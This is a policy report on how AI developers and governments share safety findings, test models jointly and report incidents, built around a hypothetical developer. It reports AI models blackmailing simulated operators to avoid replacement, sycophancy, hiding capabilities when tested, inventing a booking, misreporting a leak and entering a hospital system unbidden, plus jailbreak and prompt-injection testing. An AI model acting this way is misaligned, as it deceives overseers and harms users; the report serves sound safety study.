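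The paper's legal arguments are stronger than its factual ones because an official can check them without Google's data. Google said that parts of the draft went beyond the AI Act, and anyone can compare the two texts. The drafters later removed the measure on user numbers because the Act didn't require it. The official could pass the legal points to a lawyer straight away, but should ask Google for staff hours, costs and a specific example of a security risk before repeating its other claims to a minister.

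## Sharing safety findings between competing developers

Tarnwell's competitors can often act on its safety findings faster than a ministry can. If one of its testers finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards, the same wording may work on other companies' models. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed strings of characters that defeated the safeguards of openly released models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. A warning may therefore matter to only some competitors, and the sender usually can't tell which ones.

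Tarnwell loses little by passing the jailbreak on, because it gains nothing by keeping it secret. It can also share signs of misuse, such as the server addresses of a gang that used its model to write malware, and its methods of testing for dangerous abilities. It will want some control even over these, because a bank of test questions loses its value if a rival trains a model on the answers, and a detailed test about pathogens could help someone make them.

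Tarnwell won't share its model's weights, or parameters, because anyone with a copy could run a model that cost $250 million to train. Training methods are nearly as valuable, and release plans would let a rival time its own launch. Test results on an unreleased model are a harder case. If Tarnwell tells its rivals that its next model can design a virus, it warns them of a danger but also reveals how far ahead it is.

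### The price of caution

Tarnwell can share a warning without delaying its next model, but it might have to delay the model to act on one. Suppose Tarnwell and a rival each have a model ready, and three more months of testing would catch some dangerous faults. A company that delays loses $400 million because its sales start later, and another $300 million in sales to its rival. Its extra testing also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $300 million to each company because the public and regulators would blame both. Delaying therefore costs a company $400 million overall and leaves its rival $600 million better off.

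The table shows the results in millions of dollars, compared with both companies releasing at once.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarnwell delays** | Tarnwell +200, rival +200 | Tarnwell −400, rival +600 |
| **Tarnwell releases at once** | Tarnwell +600, rival −400 | Tarnwell 0, rival 0 |

Tarnwell is $400 million better off releasing at once, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both release, although each would gain $200 million if both delayed. Lawfare describes the likely result as a race to the bottom on safety.

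A penalty changes the outcome if its expected cost to Tarnwell is more than $400 million. The EU's maximum fine of $900 million would be enough if Tarnwell thought it had at least a 45% chance of paying it for skipping required tests. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small.

Repetition can also encourage co-operation. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each stops delaying for good once the other cheats. Cheating then earns $600 million once, while co-operating earns $200 million every time, so co-operation pays if the chance of another round is at least two in three. But each company must be able to see whether the other ran the tests, and a third developer that never delays makes the bargain less attractive to both.

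Sharing test methods can change the outcome without any agreement to delay. If a rival's ready-made tests let Tarnwell do the same checks in one month instead of three, its losses from delay fall to about $233 million, less than the $300 million it gains from the lower risk. Tarnwell would then run the tests whatever the rival did.

The real figures are unknown, but people inside the companies recognise the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei could have slowed Anthropic down without the government's help, but he could not have slowed its competitors.

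### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit to work on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress in June 2026 that these six companies were its members.

At first the Forum mostly passed on what members had already published. When Anthropic wrote about several jailbreaks, for instance, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share unpublished findings as well, though sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern",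 such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing weapons.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. If Tarnwell were a member, it could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to train its own model to refuse such requests, but not to persuade customers that the rival's model was unsafe.

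By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and computer security requests that could serve good or harmful ends. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. In May it said the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples or numbers.

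Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, meaning training a model on another model's answers in breach of its terms of service. Detecting this can improve safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also protects the members' revenue, so it is weak evidence of how much they share when only safety is at stake.

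The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is probably true, and the 2025 agreement would be less useful if members consulted their lawyers before every message. But keeping sharing separate from legal reporting also means that regulators may never hear about a flaw that six of the largest developers know about.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

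In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies wanted to find problems that each might have missed when testing its own models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

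Anthropic relied heavily on simulated situations, such as a user planning an attack or an assistant discovering that its operator was about to replace it. It reported that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about bioweapons. All the models, from both companies, sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operator to avoid replacement. All except o3 were also sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear.

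OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts.

These models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. Both companies published results in which the competitor did better, which companies rarely do in their marketing. The comparison was not quite fair, because each company had developed its models with its own tests in mind. It also covered only models that were already public, so it couldn't have stopped a dangerous release. Government institutes, by contrast, sometimes test models before release.

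The exercise also depended on goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Zaremba wanted more such tests because AI had reached a "consequential" stage.

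### The collaboration disclosed in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported it. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent.

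The main known result is a plan for a standards body modeled on FINRA, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a body with federal involvement, but the draft stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

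Under the plans described in the same article, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, since a US government centre already does. They expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments. Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

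This plan is more about setting common standards than exchanging findings. Rivals could still learn from the incident reports if these went to members as well as the authority. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were at least co-ordinating a joint statement on weaknesses that each had found in cryptography.

The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. 李 writes that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different concern, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation. All three companies already belong to the Forum, so they need to explain what the new authority could do that the Forum can't.

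### What competition law allows

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. Sharing jailbreaks should pass this test easily. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because customers would have to wait for a better product.

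Good intentions are not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. European law can be just as strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An exemption from the US Congress would not protect Tarnwell from a similar case by the Commission.

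A company can share findings while keeping the antitrust risk low. Tarnwell's lawyers would list the technical topics to be shared, exclude prices, customers and release dates, and send the information through a neutral body such as the Forum. Each company would then decide independently how to respond to a warning. Tarnwell could also describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. Customers could still sue even with the letter.

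In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April 2026 that officials talked about collaboration between AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

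The companies have said different things about whether they need an antitrust waiver to co-ordinate. Amodei wrote that co-ordinating the pace of development would require one. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane saw no need for one to co-ordinate on safety. Amodei and Lehane could both be right, since sharing findings carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Each company may lawfully decide to slow down on its own. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that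 parallel behaviour is not enough for such a case, so the consumers will need facts that suggest an actual agreement. Public praise for a competitor's essay is weak evidence of one, but several weeks of private talks may be stronger evidence.

AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a joint slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A much narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September its text was reportedly part of the annual defence bill.

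Most of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow or co-ordinate releases, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, which would also avoid the legal problem. If a government orders every developer to run a three-month test, the developers don't need to agree on it among themselves.

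### How far Chinese developers take part

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and its members have used it to defend themselves against Chinese competitors. A Chinese developer also could not easily run an exercise like the 2025 one with Anthropic, because Anthropic bars majority-Chinese-owned companies from using Claude.

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release the weights of leading models, which Tarnwell would never do. An American company can therefore test these models without asking. But criminals can download the weights on the same day, so rivals get no head start on fixing a flaw.

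Researchers from the two countries also meet. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to a list of safety research priorities through a conference process in Singapore, as did employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Agreeing on what to study is useful, but no announced agreement between American and Chinese developers provides for quickly warning each other about a new jailbreak.

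### Safety frameworks and the coordination gap

The leading developers' safety frameworks require stricter safeguards when a model reaches a given level. Anthropic defines AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses the categories "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such frameworks can control a single company's decisions but leave everyone unprepared to respond together when prevention fails.

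One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. If this were Tarnwell's model, the company's framework might require it to tighten security and stop further releases. The framework would not settle whether a cloud company in Singapore should shut down the servers running the copy, or whether a rival should pause a similar model. The people responsible might be discussing these questions for the first time during the crisis.

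Companies have little reason to fix this by themselves. Preparation benefits everyone, but the company that prepares bears the cost. Vague plans also leave managers more freedom. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to co-operate. Developers face similar uncertainty about which capabilities are too dangerous. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha notes that this responds to what other developers do, but by relaxing a commitment.

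Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios, such as the escaped model.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
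4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

In the escaped-model case, the registry might discover that Tarnwell expects the cloud company to shut down the servers, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. The two could then settle the matter in advance. Governments could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computers, and companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha cites precedents in other fields, such as the international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

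A common objection is that nobody could force companies or rival states to follow their plans. Mengesha replies that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, and that a registry could start in one country, or between two, and expand. Because a detailed plan may reveal a company's weaknesses, Mengesha would restrict access to the plans but publish the scenarios more widely.

The reply about imperfect systems is convincing only if a weak registry does no harm. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and officials might mistake the paperwork for readiness. Mengesha doesn't test the idea. Competition law could also be a problem, since a promise to pause if a rival pauses may look like an agreement to restrict supply. Having a public authority collect the plans should reduce that risk. A joint drill with a few developers and a cloud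 company would be a cheap way to find out whether the registry is worth building.

### Telling real sharing from an announcement

The text of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement isn't public, as a commenter complains in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three documents on information sharing dated between March 2025 and May 2026. They explain the categories of information well but give no figures.

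The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many days passed between discovering a flaw and warning others, and how many warnings led to a fix, all without revealing the flaws themselves. If two members had sent all 40 of the year's warnings, for example, readers would know that the other four were benefiting without contributing.

Recipients of safety findings can also supply evidence by crediting whoever reported them. Software companies often do this when they publish a fix for a flaw, and Tarnwell could do it for a rival. Results that embarrass the company publishing them are also persuasive. The 2025 mutual tests produced such results, and their reports name the models and describe the tests. Comparable evidence from the standards authority would be a published test that one of its three founders had failed.

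Researchers can run a rough check of whether warnings between members work by taking a jailbreak that one member has published and trying it on the other members' models a month later. If it still works on all of them, the warning has achieved little, but if it fails on all of them, the companies may just have read the publication. Only an auditor with access to internal records could determine whether the warning made a difference, by comparing the date Tarnwell discovered an unpublished flaw with the dates its rivals received the warning and changed their models.

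## Testing models jointly with several governments

Tests between rivals continue only while the rivals are on good terms. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

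### How a government test runs

Suppose both institutes want to test Tarnwell's new model six weeks before its release. Neither can force Tarnwell to hand it over, so they must first agree with the company on which version they get, how they protect it, who sees the results and what they may publish. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute's director said that all the leading developers had promised to work with it on tests, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand access under the AI Act.

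The results depend heavily on how much access testers have. With an ordinary customer's connection, they can check whether Tarnwell's safeguards stop a dangerous request, but when the model refuses, they can't tell what it could have answered. To find out, they need a version without the safeguards. Records of the model's reasoning help them see why it failed a task and whether a better prompt might have helped it succeed. Companies rarely give testers the model's weights.

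The testers then need a precise question, such as whether the model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. They choose tasks that help answer it, run each one several times, and give the same tasks to older models for comparison. They must also decide whether to test the model as people would normally use it or at its best, which means improving the prompts and tools until its scores stop rising. They send their findings to Tarnwell first, so it can fix faults before release. The public usually gets a shorter report that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

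The two institutes signed a memorandum on working together in April 2024. The first model they tested together before its release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published the results that November. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. In December they reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes did not judge in either report whether the model was safe to release, and Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet four weeks before the report on it came out.

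Private feedback can still change a product. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

### The network and its joint exercises

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a statement governments made in Seoul in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. It began with no formal rules for making decisions or admitting members. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that it was better understood as a gathering than an organisation.

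Its members have published the following exercises, the last of which involved only two of them.

| Exercise | Who ran it | Models tested | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, late 2024** | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | Three public benchmarks |
| **Safeguards across languages, 2025** | Singapore, with eight other members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
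| **Agents: data leaks and fraud, 2025** | Singapore, with eight other members | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 per language |
| **Agents: hacking, 2025** | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 |
| **Agents: everyday data handling, 2026** | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | Not compared | 12 scenarios |

The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so most of the reports don't name the models. The United States helped lead the pilot but isn't listed as a participant in any of the three 2025 exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI wrote.

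The language exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that, of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Both did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model resisted only about half of them. In several languages the models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. But both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

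Agents did much worse. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed a harmless one without doing damage. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%. Some of these failures weren't dangerous, since the agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

An agent can also look safe because it is less capable. When a file or web page contained hidden instructions to leak private data, both models resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results concluded that the models were worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

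The 2026 exercise gave agents routine office work, such as welcoming a new employee or answering a customer, with no attackers involved (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and wanted the supplier's name and price, which the agent wasn't allowed to reveal. In Singapore's tests, two of the three models handled the enquiry correctly in every run but also broke at least one safety rule each time. In another scenario, an agent told a customer about the confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then recorded that it had kept them secret.

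### Why the same model gets different scores

In the pilot, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the institutes compared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to different limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

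On a reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, and no correction could remove the gap. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the British and Singaporean instructions were basic. All three scores are legitimate, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help. A government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could achieve needs that kind of score, while a hospital buying a chatbot may prefer one obtained with basic instructions, like Britain's.

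Chance also affects test results. In the hacking exercise, the institutes ran every task ten times. On the easier of the two benchmarks, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so a single run could have been misleading. A setting called temperature also affects how much the answers vary. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on that benchmark by 39% but had little effect on the other model. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference.

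Some failures came from mistakes in the tests. The instructions for one task named the file encrypt.txt when it was called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Translation can introduce more of these mistakes, because names in the translated task have to match those in the agent's tools. It can also make a question meaningless. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team assessing the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

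Graders also disagree. Institutes usually have a second AI model mark the answers, because people can't read thousands of them. In the language exercise, the AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. For example, the AI grader accepted practical advice on DNA-testing a named person's hair because it came with a warning. Agents were harder to mark, and disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the language and the grader. In one case, the AI graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

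Singapore and South Korea largely solved this problem in 2026 by asking narrower questions. Their graders had to say whether any email contained an API key (a password for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". In a sample that people checked, the AI grader agreed with them on 99.3% of points in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's.

The two institutes got different results even though they used the same scenarios, models and marking rules. Each built its own test environment, with its own simulated customer and its own limit on run length. On Singapore's six scenarios, the best model did everything correctly and safely in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in Korea's. Most of the gap was in correctness rather than safety. For every model, on both countries' scenarios, the share of runs without a safety failure differed by at most 7.5 percentage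 points between the institutes, and both found the same model safest.

### A new name and a document on practice

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The change suited the United States, which by then described its own institute's work in terms of standards and innovation. In February 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

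That month the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat it, read transcripts to catch faults, and report the uncertainty in their results. The members didn't agree on how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, or on how to test a complete product as opposed to the model inside it.

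The members finished their first full guidance document in the summer of 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs, and finding bugs. Most of these problems had come up in the exercises. The members plan to cover agents in more detail next.

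The guidance isn't binding, but an outsider can use it to judge a published test. If a government reports that a model solved 45% of the hacking tasks it was given, the report should also give the number of attempts, the limits on each run, the tools the model had and the margin of error. Some omissions are justified. Even Canada's institute, which argues for as much openness as possible, would withhold weapons-related test questions and details of jailbreaks.

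### What China's absence costs

China isn't a member of the network, though Adan and colleagues thought it seemed willing to join international work on AI governance. Several of the best openly released models are Chinese, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. The network's members can test the Chinese models only after release, when it is too late to keep the weights private. They also don't know how Chinese testers got their results. If Chinese and British testers reported different scores for the same model, nobody could compare their code and logs the way the three institutes did in the pilot.

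Chinese specialists want much the same thing as the network. Both groups are working on comparable tests, but they are not comparing their tests with each other. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026) called for governments to co-ordinate their tests so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, released the report, with contributions from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The report assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical testing.

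Caution is reasonable because a method for getting a model to perform its best in a test can also help someone build a more capable one, and some tests touch on national security. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting particular Chinese researchers or universities as associates or observers, with access to only some of the work. That looks unlikely while the US government describes the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Repeating the pilot with a Chinese institute would carry much less risk, because the pilot's mathematics and reading questions were already public.

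### Shared scientific reports

Governments also co-operate by asking scientists to summarise the evidence on AI. The most comprehensive result is the International AI Safety Report, which covers what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, have nominated advisers. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the second.

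The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May, covers what researchers should work on next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and of Chinese universities and companies. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "not a policy document". Its most important warning for testers is that some models can now tell when they are being tested, and may hide what they can do. Testers had already seen a mild form of this in the Singapore-Korea exercise. When a travel site didn't load, one agent concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment" and invented a flight booking.

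The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel has since produced a preliminary report.

These reports can't bind governments or companies, but they can make it harder for a minister to dismiss a risk as one country's opinion, especially when both Chinese and Western scientists have signed. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because some of the same people write them. Bengio chairs the first report and sits on the steering committee for the second.

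### How solid is the cooperation?

Supporters can argue that comparable tests are the most solid result of international co-operation on AI safety, with a more direct effect than most summit declarations. The participating institutes have published methods and figures that others can check. They also found faults that one institute working alone might have missed, such as the one Singapore found in its mathematics score.

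The institutes have learned a great deal about why their test results differ, but those results are not yet reliably comparable. In 2026, two institutes still couldn't reproduce each other's scores. The institutes' joint work has so far produced shared knowledge of how to test models, which is useful to any government that has to judge a company's evidence.

Joint testing is seriously limited because developers choose whether to give access. None of the network's reports describes a test of an unreleased model. Access before release has come through agreements with individual governments, mainly the American and British ones, so a Kenyan official may learn about a dangerous ability only when the public does. Sharing results more widely would help, but Adan and colleagues warn that companies may then be less willing to let anyone test. Tarnwell might let two institutes test its unreleased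 model but refuse if ten governments would see the findings.

The institutes are also short of people and time. About 70 people contributed to the 2025 agent exercise, yet its data-leak and fraud results come from a single run for each model in each language. The hacking team had time to try only two changes to the agents' instructions. CSIS points out that many international initiatives compete for the same small group of officials who understand the subject.

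Neither Britain's institute nor CAISI has the legal power to block a model, so a bad test result doesn't have to stop a release. The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 relied on export law and didn't follow from a joint government test. Acting on a bad result is up to those outside the network. A company may fix the fault, as OpenAI did, or a regulator such as the EU's AI Office may use its own powers.

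### Could one country accept another's test?

Mutual recognition lets a manufacturer have a kettle tested in one country and use the certificate in another. Tarnwell cannot have its model tested in Singapore and use the result this way in Seoul, because there is currently no such certificate for AI models. The EU, California and South Korea require developers to assess their own models, and none of them requires government approval that another government could recognise.

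Even with such a requirement, the measurements would have to be more precise. Suppose both countries required an agent to avoid safety failures in at least half its runs. On Singapore's scenarios, one model in the 2026 exercise did so in 55% of runs in Singapore's environment and 47% in Korea's, so it would have passed in one country and failed in the other. Chance alone could explain the difference. With 60 runs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, even if every run is independent. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 1,000 runs.

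The countries would also need to agree on how to decide which laboratories are competent and on when a changed model needs a new test. The retesting rule is needed because Tarnwell may change its filters every week, whereas a kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory.

CSIS suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which governments measure models on the same scale and each chooses its own limit, as they do for cars and aircraft. Korea could then accept Singapore's transcripts and settings as evidence, grade them by its own rules, and repeat a sample of the runs. This would be interoperability in the narrow sense, and it would save Tarnwell much of the cost of a second test. It would work best for tests of risks like data leaks, where both sides can see every question. In tests for biological weapons risks, Korean officials might have to rely on a result without seeing the questions.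 Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence.

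## Reporting an AI incident to the countries it affects

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer at Tarnwell checks the logs of an internal test and finds that an agent spent part of the weekend in a Lyon hospital's booking system and copied a file of appointments. Nobody told it to, and the hospital hasn't noticed. Tarnwell has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

### From a log entry to a public account

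Tarnwell should first stop the agent, save the logs and search its other tests for similar behaviour. It can search only as far back as its records go. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare breach, which it discovered almost two months after it happened.

It then has to find out whose system the agent entered. The log contains only a numerical address, which may belong to a cloud company in Ireland that rents the server to the firm that runs the hospital's bookings. The cloud company can pass on a warning, and so can France's national cyber emergency team. Most countries have a similar team.

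Meanwhile, Tarnwell's lawyers work out which laws require a report. That depends on where the server is, whose data the agent copied and where Tarnwell sells the model. The answer may take days, but the hospital needs the warning whatever the law says, so Tarnwell shouldn't delay it.

The first notice can be short. It should cover what happened and when, which system the agent entered, whether it still has access, and which engineer to phone. A company that waits until it understands everything will report too late. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, avoids this delay by splitting the report into stages: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later.

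The technical details come next, and they depend on the recipient. The hospital needs the times, the addresses the agent used and the files it opened, so it can check its own records instead of relying on Tarnwell's account. A regulator will also want to know which model was involved and which safeguards failed. The logs may contain patients' data, so Tarnwell should send only the relevant lines, over a secure connection.

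The hospital then repairs its system, and Tarnwell changes how it runs its tests, for example by cutting test agents off from the live internet. Tarnwell should publish an account only after the repair, because an earlier one could show attackers how to break into the hospital's system. If the account gives the dates of the incident, its discovery, the first notice and the repair, outsiders can see how long each step took.

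### Deadlines and definitions

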